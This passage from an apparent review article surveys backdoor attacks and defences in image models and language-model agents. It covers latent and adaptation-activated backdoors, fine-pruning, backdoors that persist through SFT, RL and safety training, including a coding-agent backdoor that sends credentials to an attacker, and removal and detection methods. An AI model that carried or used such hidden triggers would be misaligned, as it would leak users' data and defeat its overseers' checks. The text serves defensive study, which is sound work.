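| Backdoor strengthened 10 times | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| Backdoor strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The neurons that had responded to the trigger in the US network still did so in the Swedish one. But most of the damage was gone, since the US network had classified only 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. These neurons probably stayed inactive on clean Swedish signs, so the new final layers never learned a particular response to them, and the trigger disturbed the answer without steering it towards any label. Strengthening the backdoor increased the disturbance, but the strongest version was 13 percentage points less accurate on clean signs than the network without a backdoor, which a developer would probably notice.

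Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, found a way to control the label as well. Their "latent backdoor" ties the trigger to the latent representation of the target class instead of to a label, so the published model doesn't need to include that class. In one scenario, an attacker publishes a face-recognition model with backdoors for several politicians. One of the politicians later becomes president, and the White House adds the president's face to a system built on that model, which completes the backdoor.

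The method works because the frozen layers process every image first. Let $h$ be the frozen layers and $g$ the layers that the developer retrains, so that the adapted network computes $g(h(x))$. The attacker adjusts $h$ so that a triggered image $\tilde{x}$ has nearly the same representation as a genuine image $x_t$ of the target class. Then

$$h(\tilde{x}) \approx h(x_t) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(h(\tilde{x})) \approx g(h(x_t))$$

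The attacker doesn't need to know anything about $g$. If the developer trains $g$ well enough to recognise the target class, it will also label triggered images as that class.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks, first with between 3 and 50 images of the target class and then with a single image. The last column gives the clean accuracy in the tests with several images, followed in brackets by the accuracy of a network adapted from a model without a backdoor.

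| Task | ASR, several target images | ASR, one target image | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% (96.0%) |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% (84.7%) |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% (97.4%) |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% (90.4%) |

In further tests, Yao and colleagues collected the target images themselves, for instance by photographing stop signs with a phone or searching for politicians online. With several images, the attack success rate was between 90.8% and 100%. The attacker's pictures can therefore come from a different source than the developer's, but these tests don't show whether the trigger would work in front of a camera.

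The attack failed when the developer changed the frozen layers. In a face-recognition network with 16 layers and a backdoor in the 14th, fine-tuning any earlier layer reduced the ASR to 0%. The clean training images keep the target class recognisable as $h$ changes during fine-tuning, but no training image keeps the triggered representation close to the target's, so the two move apart.

Developers have reasons not to fine-tune every layer. A network fine-tuned on few images may memorise them and do worse on new ones, and clean accuracy fell as Yao and colleagues fine-tuned more layers. In their tutorials at the time, Google and Facebook suggested retraining only the last layer. An attacker who supplies the model can also recommend which layers to freeze, since suppliers normally include such instructions.

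### Fine-pruning and the attacker who expects it

Even fine-tuning every layer doesn't reliably remove a conventional backdoor. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) fine-tuned three backdoored networks on clean data. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% for face recognition, but only from 77% to 43.5% for speech and from 99.1% to 92.1% for traffic signs. They explain that a backdoor can depend on neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. Those neurons don't affect the loss on clean data, so minimizing that loss doesn't require changing them.

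Fine-pruning removes these neurons before fine-tuning the rest:

1. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last feature-extracting layer.
2. The defender deletes the least active neuron, checks clean accuracy and repeats, stopping when accuracy has dropped by a chosen amount.
3. The defender fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which restores lost accuracy and changes the neurons that are left.

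At first, pruning has no visible effect because it removes neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs use. It then reaches the neurons that respond only to the trigger, and the ASR falls sharply. In the three networks, this drop came after the researchers removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer. Pruning alone reduced the ASR to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs, while lowering clean accuracy by about 4%.

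But pruning works only if the backdoor uses different neurons from the main task. Liu and colleagues also designed an attack in which both use the same small group of neurons. The other neurons stay in the network as decoys, and a defender who prunes the least active neurons first removes these before reaching the backdoor. In the face-recognition network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning reduced the ASR. In the speech network, reducing the ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

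But sharing neurons makes the backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning, because clean inputs now activate the neurons the backdoor depends on. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for both attacks.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware attack | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
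| Speech, pruning-aware attack | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs, pruning-aware attack | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning was at least as effective as fine-tuning in every test and never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. Liu and colleagues say that the two work equally well against the pruning-aware attack, but in the speech network the ASR was 52% after fine-tuning and 0% after fine-pruning. The traffic-sign figures of 29% and 37% are high partly because any wrong answer counted as a success. Gu and colleagues' honestly trained network would score about 9% on the same measure, because a sticker alone causes some errors, but a good part of both figures can still be attributed to the backdoor.

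Fine-pruning was also much faster than retraining. Fine-tuning one of the networks took less than an hour, while training it from scratch could take more than six days. But Liu and colleagues could not guarantee that fine-pruning would always work. The attacker chooses the weights that fine-tuning starts from, and might find some that lead to another backdoored model. Adding random noise to the weights first could prevent this, but with enough noise, fine-tuning would amount to retraining from scratch.

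### A low success rate is not the same as removal

Researchers have since disagreed about whether fine-tuning alone is enough. Sha and colleagues argued that it is in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022). Others considered ordinary fine-tuning too weak and proposed stronger versions, such as FT-SAM, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they shift slightly.

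Some of the disagreement may come from how the researchers set up their tests. In *Dormant Backdoor* (AAAI 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested an ordinary patch backdoor in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned the model on clean images with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. When they had planted the backdoor using other classes from the same dataset, the ASR after fine-tuning was between 69% and 99% on five datasets. When they had planted it using ImageNet, the ASR was between 4% and 64%. On one collection of everyday objects, the ASR was 78.5% in the first case and 4.5% in the second. Depending on which test they ran, researchers could conclude that fine-tuning does little to remove a backdoor or that it is almost enough.

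Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*: a low ASR doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. They cleaned backdoored image classifiers with five methods, including FT-SAM, and all five reduced the ASR to very low levels. They then trained each cleaned model for five passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. These few amounted to less than 1% of the original poisoned samples, or fewer than 25 images for a CIFAR-10 model with a 5% poisoning ratio.

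All the cleaned models quickly relearned the backdoor. On average, the attack success rate recovered by about 82% for the pruning method ANP and about 85% for the fine-tuning method FST, two of the best defences by the usual measure. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn it from the same training. This comparison is essential because a clean model can also learn a simple backdoor from a few dozen mislabelled images if it trains on them for long enough. The cleaned models learned much faster, which suggests that they retained part of what they had learned from the original poisoned samples.

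One cleaning method did pass the test. Min and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored model on images that had the real trigger and correct labels, and the attack success rate stayed low even after the extra training. A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, but the result shows that a model can be cleaned this thoroughly without retraining it from scratch.

To explain the difference, they looked at the models on a straight line between the cleaned weights $\theta_c$ and the backdoored weights $\theta_b$:

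$$\theta(s) = (1-s)\,\theta_c + s\,\theta_b, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

The usual methods left the cleaned model too close, along this line, to the region where the ASR is high, so a little training could return it there. Training on the real trigger moved it further away. Min and colleagues therefore propose a defence that reconstructs a likely trigger and uses it to push the model further from the backdoored one. They report that the ASR then stays low after retraining on poisoned samples.

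A better test of removal would therefore compare a cleaned model with one that never had the backdoor. The two should have similar ASRs and need similar amounts of poisoned data to learn the backdoor. How much this matters in practice depends on whether the attacker can add samples to later training. Min and colleagues also describe an attack that needs no such access. It adds a small disturbance to each triggered image. Their first version also fooled clean models, as an adversarial example might, so they added a penalty to make the attack depend on what was left of the backdoor.

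Most published defences have not been tested this rigorously. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, both collections of very small images. Only about 20% of the papers used the full-sized ImageNet collection, and few tested an attacker who knew about the defence. In more than 3,000 experiments of their own, Abad and colleagues found that good results on easy datasets did not carry over to harder ones. Fine-pruning is among the three defences that researchers most often use for comparison, so a new method that beats it on CIFAR-10 has passed a fairly easy test.

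### Backdoors that adaptation activates

The latent backdoor needed the developer's training to complete it, and it survived that training only because some layers were frozen. In more recent attacks, the backdoor stays inactive in the published model and begins to work when someone adapts it.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) attacks visual prompt learning, a way to adapt a model with little computation. The developer freezes the model's weights and trains a "prompt", such as a border of coloured pixels to put around every input image. The border changes the model's outputs so that its existing classes can stand for new ones. The attacker trains the original model, known as the backbone, so that the trigger works only on images that also have a learned prompt. The attacker repeatedly learns a prompt as a future developer might, then adjusts the backbone to respond to the trigger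 when that prompt is present.

One backdoored backbone adapted to CIFAR-10 had an ASR of 98.66%, compared with 12.44% for a clean backbone adapted in the same way. Without a prompt, the trigger sent only 0.10% of ImageNet test images to the target class, the same as in a clean model. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes also makes up 0.10% of the test images, so the trigger had no visible effect.

The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what prompt the user will train. When Yang and colleagues used a patch of pixels instead of a border, the ASR was still 97.28%, and it was 97.64% when they prepared the backdoor with a different set of photographs with similar classes. With photographs of faces, however, the adapted model was only 11.5% accurate on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which is close to guessing, so no user would deploy it.

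A backdoored backbone may even look better than a clean one. In a version of the attack on satellite images where any wrong answer counted as success, the adapted model was 95.2% accurate on images without the trigger, about 18.5 percentage points higher than with a clean backbone. The attacker had already trained the backdoored backbone on similar images. That backbone's accuracy on ImageNet was about 3.6 points lower, which a user could notice by comparing it with the original model's published figure.

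Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes tests of six defences against *BadBone*. Two scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, detected none of the six poisoned models. A third detected the models built on the largest backbone but missed most of the others. One repair method suppressed the backdoor but left the model too damaged to use. According to Help Net Security, nobody has found this attack in a deployed system, and it works only if the user chooses prompt learning and follows the supplier's instructions for matching old classes to new ones.

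Fine-tuning activates Dormant Backdoor, the main attack in the AAAI paper. The attacker simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on public images and adjusts the published weights so that the trigger works after those steps but not before. An extra loss term keeps the published model's outputs close to those of a clean model. The idea is that different people's fine-tuning changes a model in broadly similar ways, so a simulation on one dataset can predict the effect of fine-tuning on another.

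In the tests with LoRA, the ASR was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five datasets, including when the attacker had used only ImageNet. With full fine-tuning it was 96.5%, but this figure seems to come from the easier setting, where the attacker had used other classes from the same dataset, because the default result in that comparison is identical to the one in the easier setting. Li and colleagues say that the attacker needs no knowledge of the user's task, but their evidence is limited because the datasets show animals, flowers, food, scenes and everyday objects, much of which ImageNet also covers, and the user trained on only 16 images per class.

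In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) tested a larger change of task by fine-tuning every layer of an ImageNet model on satellite photographs in 45 classes. After fine-tuning, four earlier attacks of this kind, including the latent backdoor, had ASRs between 2% and 22%, while the new attack reached 87%. In the new attack, the attacker optimises the trigger on several simulated fine-tuned models, trains the backbone on the expected task and the backdoor together, and then suppresses the backdoor before publishing the model. They did not test Dormant Backdoor, so the two attacks can't be ranked.

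Training on the expected task before publication seems to help the backdoor persist, since models that had learned this task better tended to have a higher ASR after fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues suggest that the backdoor then relies on the same features as the task, so fine-tuning can't easily change one without the other. In the pruning-aware attack, similar sharing exposes the backdoor to fine-tuning instead of protecting it. The difference may be that the attacker in Jin and colleagues' work has already trained the model for the user's task, so fine-tuning has less to change.

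The attacker must therefore guess the task fairly well. A backdoor prepared on photographs of house numbers almost disappeared when the user fine-tuned the model on handwritten digits, although both datasets have the same ten classes. The share of images that the trigger switched to the target class fell from 45% to 0.04%. Jin and colleagues use this stricter measure because an ordinary ASR can count images that a model assigns to the target class even without the trigger. On tissue slides with only two classes, the latent backdoor had an ordinary ASR of 57%, but the trigger switched 1.9% of the images.

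### Testing again after adaptation

Because of these attacks, a clean result on a downloaded model is weak evidence about the model its owner eventually deploys. The same is true when someone cleans a model and then fine-tunes it again. Jin and colleagues measured this on the satellite task, cleaning the model with either fine-pruning's pruning step or MIMIC, a form of distillation that relies on a reference model. The last column shows the ASR after fine-tuning on only clean images.

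| Defence | ASR right after the defence | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None, published model | 0.01% | 87% |
| Pruning the published model | 0.2% | 60% |
| Pruning the fine-tuned model | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC on the published model, clean reference | 0.3% | 20% |
| MIMIC on the published model, pruned reference | 3.8% | 47% |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, clean reference | 0.3% | 7% |
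| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, pruned reference | 2.9% | 25% |

Min and colleagues needed a few poisoned images to bring a backdoor back, but this backdoor returned without any. Pruning the fine-tuned model also lowered clean accuracy from 93% to 62%, so an owner would almost certainly have to fine-tune it again, which raised the ASR from 20% to 48%. The averages come from a handful of models, and some are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 47% in the table extends 25 points either way. MIMIC worked best with a clean reference model and after fine-tuning, but an owner with a trustworthy clean model could often use that instead.

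The owner should therefore run backdoor tests on the final version of the model, after the last round of training and with any learned prompt in place. A scanner can then examine an active backdoor, but may still miss it. Neural Cleanse flagged only one of Jin and colleagues' five fine-tuned models, and the true target class was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. CLIP-Inspector, a scanner designed for CLIP, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models and repaired them, lowering the ASR to 2.15% while clean accuracy stayed at 95%. It doesn't work on other kinds of model.

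## Persistence in language models after further training

A language model usually goes through several kinds of training, and different organisations may run them. A backdoor introduced early has to survive all the later training.

### The stages a backdoor must outlast

Pretraining produces a model that writes fluently but doesn't reliably follow instructions, so developers add further stages, together called post-training:

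- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on requests paired with good answers. For an agent, the examples are recordings of completed tasks, including each command along the way.
- Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from such pairs to score answers, and the language model learns to earn high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a scoring model.
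- Reinforcement learning on tasks has the model attempt something checkable, such as fixing a bug, and rewards success. A common version, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the better ones more likely.

If an attacker plants text on the web, it enters the model's training data at pretraining, and the backdoor has to survive every later stage. A vendor who sells recordings of agents at work can introduce a backdoor at supervised fine-tuning, so it only has to survive the stages after that. A supplier of open weights can plant a backdoor after finishing all its own training, but customers may then fine-tune the model and run reinforcement learning on it.

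As with image models, later training data rarely contain the trigger, so if the backdoor weakens, this is a side effect of weight changes the developer made for other reasons.

### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, work out when that side effect hurts a backdoor and when it helps. They define the backdoor loss as

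$$L_{bd}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x_\delta)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the attacker's output $a^*$ on a triggered input $x_\delta$. A low backdoor loss means a reliable backdoor. The developer is lowering a different loss, $L_{cl}$, measured on clean data.

Each loss has a gradient, which points in the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest. Call the two gradients $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weights against the clean gradient:

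$$\theta' = \theta - \eta G_{cl}$$

For a small change $d$ in the weights, the backdoor loss changes by about $G_{bd}^\top d$. Substituting $d = -\eta G_{cl}$ gives

$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^\top G_{cl}$$

The inner product $G_{bd}^\top G_{cl}$ is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. A step that lowers the clean loss then also lowers the backdoor loss, so the developer unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. When the inner product is negative, the same step weakens the backdoor. When the gradients are at right angles, the step has no effect on the backdoor to first order.

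Zhan and colleagues use this equation to define two properties of a backdoored model. Strength is high when the backdoor loss is low, and gradient compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient:

$$S = -\log(L_{bd} + \epsilon) \qquad\qquad C = \frac{G_{bd}^\top G_{cl}}{\|G_{bd}\|}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the logarithm finite if the loss reaches zero.

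As a toy example, suppose a model has a backdoor loss of 0.01 on a single triggered input, so it gives the attacker's output with probability $e^{-0.01}$, or about 0.99. If each training step on clean data raises that loss by 0.005, then after 100 steps the loss is 0.01 + 100 × 0.005 = 0.51, and the probability has fallen to $e^{-0.51}$, or about 0.60.

Strengthening a backdoor should prolong it much more in practice than in the toy case, where starting from a loss of 0.00001 instead of 0.01 would make it last only two steps longer. The gradient of $-\log p$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-p$, so when the model is almost certain of the attacker's output, the backdoor loss is nearly flat and clean steps hardly move it at first. If each step raised the loss by 5% of its current value, the loss would take about 80 steps to get from 0.01 to 0.5, but about 220 steps from 0.00001.

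The approximation also breaks down over long training. It uses the gradients at the starting weights, but both gradients change as the weights move. The clean gradient usually shrinks as the model fits the clean data, so erosion may slow. The equation also ignores the curvature of the loss. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, derive an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. In that bound, the benefit of well-aligned gradients grows in proportion to the distance the weights travel, but the curvature term grows with the square of that distance, so the bound offers the attacker little assurance once the weights have moved far.

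### A backdoor in three coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested backdoor persistence on open-weight coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a particular comment in the code, and the malicious output was a command that sends a file of credentials to the attacker. They planted the backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples, and each pair showed the same situation with and without the trigger.

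They then continued training as an unsuspecting developer would, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 recordings of solved programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on 1,600 tasks. The GRPO reward was highest for resolving the issue, with partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one. The attacker and the developer used different tasks. To measure the ASR, the researchers gave each model 100 partly completed tasks containing the trigger and checked whether its next action was the malicious command.

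| Model | ASR after planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. The models never issued the command in the 100 matching tasks without the trigger.

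Reinforcement learning had much less opportunity to change the model, though, because it used a hundredth of fine-tuning's learning rate and made a twentieth as many updates. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning weakens backdoors less than fine-tuning does when both change the weights by similar amounts.

Zhan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning sometimes raises the attack success rate. When they put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the task, the 30-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 6% to 12%. That is six more successes in 100 tasks, which could easily be chance. In an earlier run, where the attacker's and developer's data partly overlapped, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 51% to 70%, which is less likely to be chance. The researchers consider it an open question what caused these increases and whether they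 can be reproduced.

More fine-tuning helped much only when the data were new. Another 3,100 updates on the same 5,000 recordings lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's ASR from 20% to 17%. The researchers then continued training in two ways from a checkpoint near the end of that run. The ASR stayed at 16% for 800 updates on the old recordings, but fell to 2% after 3,100 updates on 4,871 unused ones. This fits the gradient account, because a model has little left to learn from recordings it has already trained on several times, so its weights barely move. But the second continuation was longer and used recordings of failed attempts, so novelty may not be the only reason. The researchers also didn't establish that the model remained as useful.

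### How an attacker can raise survival

Zhan and colleagues tested their two factors by making many variants of one backdoored model and fine-tuning each on clean data. Among variants with similar compatibility, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with higher compatibility usually kept more of the backdoor. The researchers could hold the other factor only approximately constant, and these tests used the earlier, partly overlapping data.

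An attacker can prepare a backdoor for later training before releasing the model. Zhan and colleagues trained their backdoored models further to strengthen the backdoor and reduce its conflict with ordinary agent training. They used separate recordings to estimate the effect of the developer's training. This extra preparation raised the attack success rate after clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74% on the 7-billion-parameter model, from 8% to 21% on the smallest and from 7% to 37% on the largest. Reinforcement learning again changed these rates by no more than two percentage points.

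The ordinary backdoors had an ASR of 100% when the researchers planted them, so a perfect score at release does not show how much of a backdoor will survive further training. In two failed variants of the method, the backdoors fired on 87% and 99% of clean inputs, and clean fine-tuning reduced the ASR to zero within one pass over the data. Clean examples directly correct a backdoor that fires without its trigger, but not one that fires only when the trigger is present.

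Besides using few test tasks, the study covers only one trigger, one malicious command and one agent framework, and the attacker knew both the framework and the kind of work the agent would do. Planting the backdoor also reduced the number of standard programming problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer who checked the downloaded model against its published scores would probably reject it before fine-tuning it. The survival method caused no further loss at the end of training, but this was measured against a model that the attack had already damaged.

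### Studies that found higher survival

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training. The researchers planted backdoors through fine-tuning they controlled. The backdoors remained active after supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well on prompts that provoke bad behaviour. In one configuration, as Zhan and colleagues recount, triggered models inserted vulnerabilities into code slightly more often after reinforcement learning, and Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved coding ability as possible explanations.

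According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The unsafe behaviour then appeared less often in tests but was still there. Some attackers add near-miss examples to make a trigger more selective, and the defender's training examples had a similar effect.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, gave the attacker much less power. The attacker could add documents amounting to 0.1% of the pretraining text but had no control over their order or over later training. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They tested three backdoors and one attack without a trigger:

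- A backdoor that produces gibberish survived, affecting up to 100% of triggered prompts after both stages. It still worked clearly when the poisoned share was 0.001%, or about a million tokens.
- A backdoor that repeats the user's confidential prompt survived in the larger models, which leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack.
- A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests had no consistent effect on safety after training.
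- An attempt to change the model's beliefs, such as which of two products is better, survived without any trigger.

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the final model differs measurably from an unpoisoned one. They had no success rate from before post-training for most of the attacks, because a model that has only been through pretraining doesn't hold conversations reliably. For those attacks, their results show that an effect was present after post-training, but not how much of the original effect survived.

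Hu and colleagues tested their pretraining backdoors after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, and suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through these stages. Their poisoned agents never issued the attacker's command on a standard set of command-line requests at any of the three stages, and matched an unpoisoned agent on ordinary benchmarks.

In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the attacker supplies an agent model that was fine-tuned on poisoned data. The poisoning ratio was 50% for an agent that uses software tools and 25% for one that browses the web. Both backdoors leak user information. A customer then fine-tunes the model on clean data. After thousands of clean examples, the attack success rate was still above 90% for tool use and at 100% for web browsing. The agents initially got better at their intended tasks during this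 training.

Boisvert and colleagues also ran GRPO directly on a tool-using agent with a poisoning ratio of 5%. Three passes over 200 clean tasks raised its task success from 35.4% to 45.3% but barely changed its attack success rate, which went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which an agent can do while leaking the customer's data, so it did not penalize leaking even if the trigger appeared.

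The most persistent backdoors come from P-Trojan, an attack by Cui and colleagues. It selects a trigger for which the backdoor gradient and the clean gradient point in similar directions. The attacker trains the model on a film-review task before release and has no control afterwards. The user then fine-tunes it on clean film reviews, followed by programming and mathematics. On three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the attack success rate was 100% at release and at least 99% after all the fine-tuning. With an ordinary rare-word trigger, the rate fell from 87% to 2% on one of these models and from 46% to 0% on another.

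P-Trojan made the model worse at mathematics, which the headline figure does not show. After the last round of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the backdoor answered 41% of problems correctly, compared with 58.9% for a model without one.

| Study | What the attacker controlled | Later training | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary backdoor | All training before release | SFT, then GRPO | 100% | 7–20% |
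| *Sleeper Agents* | Fine-tuning after pretraining | SFT, RLHF or adversarial training | Backdoor active | Backdoor still active |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.1% of pretraining text | SFT, then DPO | Mostly unmeasured | Gibberish up to 100%; harmful compliance no measurable effect |
| Boisvert and colleagues, supplied model | All training before release | SFT on clean agent data | Near 100% | Above 90% and 100% |
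| Boisvert and colleagues, poisoned recordings | 5% of fine-tuning data | GRPO | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Cui and colleagues | All training before release | SFT on the same task, then on others | 100% | 99–100% |

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure persistence differently. Cui and colleagues divide the final ASR by the initial one. One attack in their comparison scored 100% on two models even though it worked only about half the time, because its ASR had been just as low at release. Zhang and colleagues require only a measurable difference from a clean model. The 20% reported by Zhan and colleagues would be a success under Zhang and colleagues' definition but a heavy loss under Cui and colleagues'.

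Whether a backdoor persists also depends on the behaviour it triggers. Safety training includes many harmful requests paired with refusals, which directly works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with such requests. It contains nothing that discourages gibberish after a rare string. This may explain why only the harmful-compliance backdoor disappeared in Zhang and colleagues' tests. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result. In one test, the attacker poisoned 0.5% (about 22) of the 4,500 refusal examples used in supervised fine-tuning. Clean DPO on a harmlessness dataset then deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes.

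Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with *Sleeper Agents*, which planted backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. That probably produced much stronger backdoors than poisoned documents scattered thinly through web data could. The smaller models' failure to comply with harmful requests may also reflect their limited ability. With the trigger present, they often produced broken text instead of a refusal or a useful answer, so the poisoned documents had some effect. A more capable model might have learned the full behaviour.

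Differences in the clean data probably explain some of the gap between Boisvert and colleagues' 100% and Zhan and colleagues' 7–20%. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned their web agent on a clean version of its original training dataset. They meant this as a strong defence because the data show the correct action in familiar situations, but by the gradient account it could be a weak one, because the model already fits those examples and would change little. For the tool-using agent, all but 70 of the clean examples were general ones from outside the benchmark. Zhan and colleagues' developer used new tasks of the same kind as the attacker's.

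A small change in the set-up can affect how well a backdoor survives. In Zhan and colleagues' earlier, partly overlapping data, the ordinary backdoor kept an attack success rate of 40% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% on the smallest, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. On the same earlier data, P-Trojan reached 52%, better than the ordinary backdoor but far below the near-perfect survival in Cui and colleagues' own tests.

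Backdoors planted during fine-tuning don't always survive later training well, either. Souly and colleagues found that 50 to 100 examples of safe behaviour sharply weakened but didn't quite remove a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate of Wen and colleagues' text-length backdoor dropped to about 40% after fine-tuning on another task. It will be hard to separate the effects of planting method, behaviour and clean data until someone puts the same backdoors through the same sequence of later training.

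### Why rehearsing old data can preserve a backdoor

A model that learns a new task often gets worse at earlier ones. To prevent this, developers may mix some of the old training examples into the new data, which is called replay or rehearsal. They can also freeze the weights that matter most for the earlier tasks.

Cui and colleagues compared these options on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, as it moved from film reviews to programming and mathematics.

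| Later training | ASR | Accuracy on film reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks only | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| New tasks with replay of clean reviews | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| New tasks with some weights frozen | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

The replayed reviews contained no trigger, yet they preserved the backdoor. One possible explanation is that the attacker had aligned the backdoor with the review task, so a training step that lowers the loss on clean reviews tends to lower the backdoor loss too. Another is that replay kept the weights near values that suited the old task. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it doesn't include an ordinary trigger with and without replay.

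The main P-Trojan results used replay in the last round of training, so the backdoor's near-perfect survival depends partly on the user choosing to use replay. A user who doesn't need the old task could skip replay, but the backdoor in this model still worked two-thirds of the time without it.

### Removing a backdoor deliberately

Since ordinary training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, researchers have built methods to remove those whose triggers the defender doesn't know. Two of these methods start by planting another backdoor. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the defender adds a backdoor with a known trigger, then fine-tunes the model to refuse inputs containing that trigger. This also substantially lowers the ASR of the unknown backdoor. The paper's explanation is that different backdoors for the same task may share internal mechanisms, so disabling one damages the other. Across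 three model families, the method caused no substantial loss on a test of conversation quality. But the sharing applies to backdoors within one task, so a defender may have to guess roughly what the hidden backdoor does.

*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) also uses known backdoors to eliminate unknown ones. On three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method reduced the average attack success rate to between 2.9% and 5.9% for triggers ranging from one word to a paragraph, with no visible loss of usefulness. A 5% success rate is still a serious risk if the attacker can try repeatedly and a single success leaks a customer's passwords.

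A backdoor is easier to remove if the defender can reconstruct its trigger. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies this to models that fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The method searches for the trigger, then trains the model on 512 clean prompts to stop responding to it. Across twelve groups of tests, the mean attack success rate (ASR) fell from 95% to 1%, while the usefulness score went from 3.57 to 3.56. When an attacker tried to hide the trigger's effect on the model's first predictions, this weakened the attack itself, reducing its ASR from 82% to 6%. An attacker might also adapt by using triggers made of several tokens, and results for this kind of model may not carry over to ordinary chatbots.

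*Critical-CoT* (2026) fine-tunes models to notice malicious steps in their own reasoning. This cut the attack success rate from over 80% to below 1% for attacks hidden in a prompt's examples, which leave the weights unchanged. It also suppressed backdoors planted by fine-tuning, but those models remained worse at mathematics, mainly because the attacker's training had already destroyed some of their ability.

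Other defences need more computing power. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests defences on backdoors that make a model favour or disparage a subject. CleanGen, one of the more successful, doubles the computing overhead because it needs a second language model in memory, while CROW needs only one. Removing some of the backdoors made the models less useful, apparently because the training that planted the backdoor had also improved their ordinary answers.

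False alarms can make a detector useless. Boisvert and colleagues tested Watch the Weights, which flags unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning changed a model. It caught every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless tool-use tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks, because its baseline for normal behaviour came from data unlike the real work. Cui and colleagues tested a different detector, BadActs, on P-Trojan and found that it caught 99% of triggered inputs and flagged 10% of clean ones.

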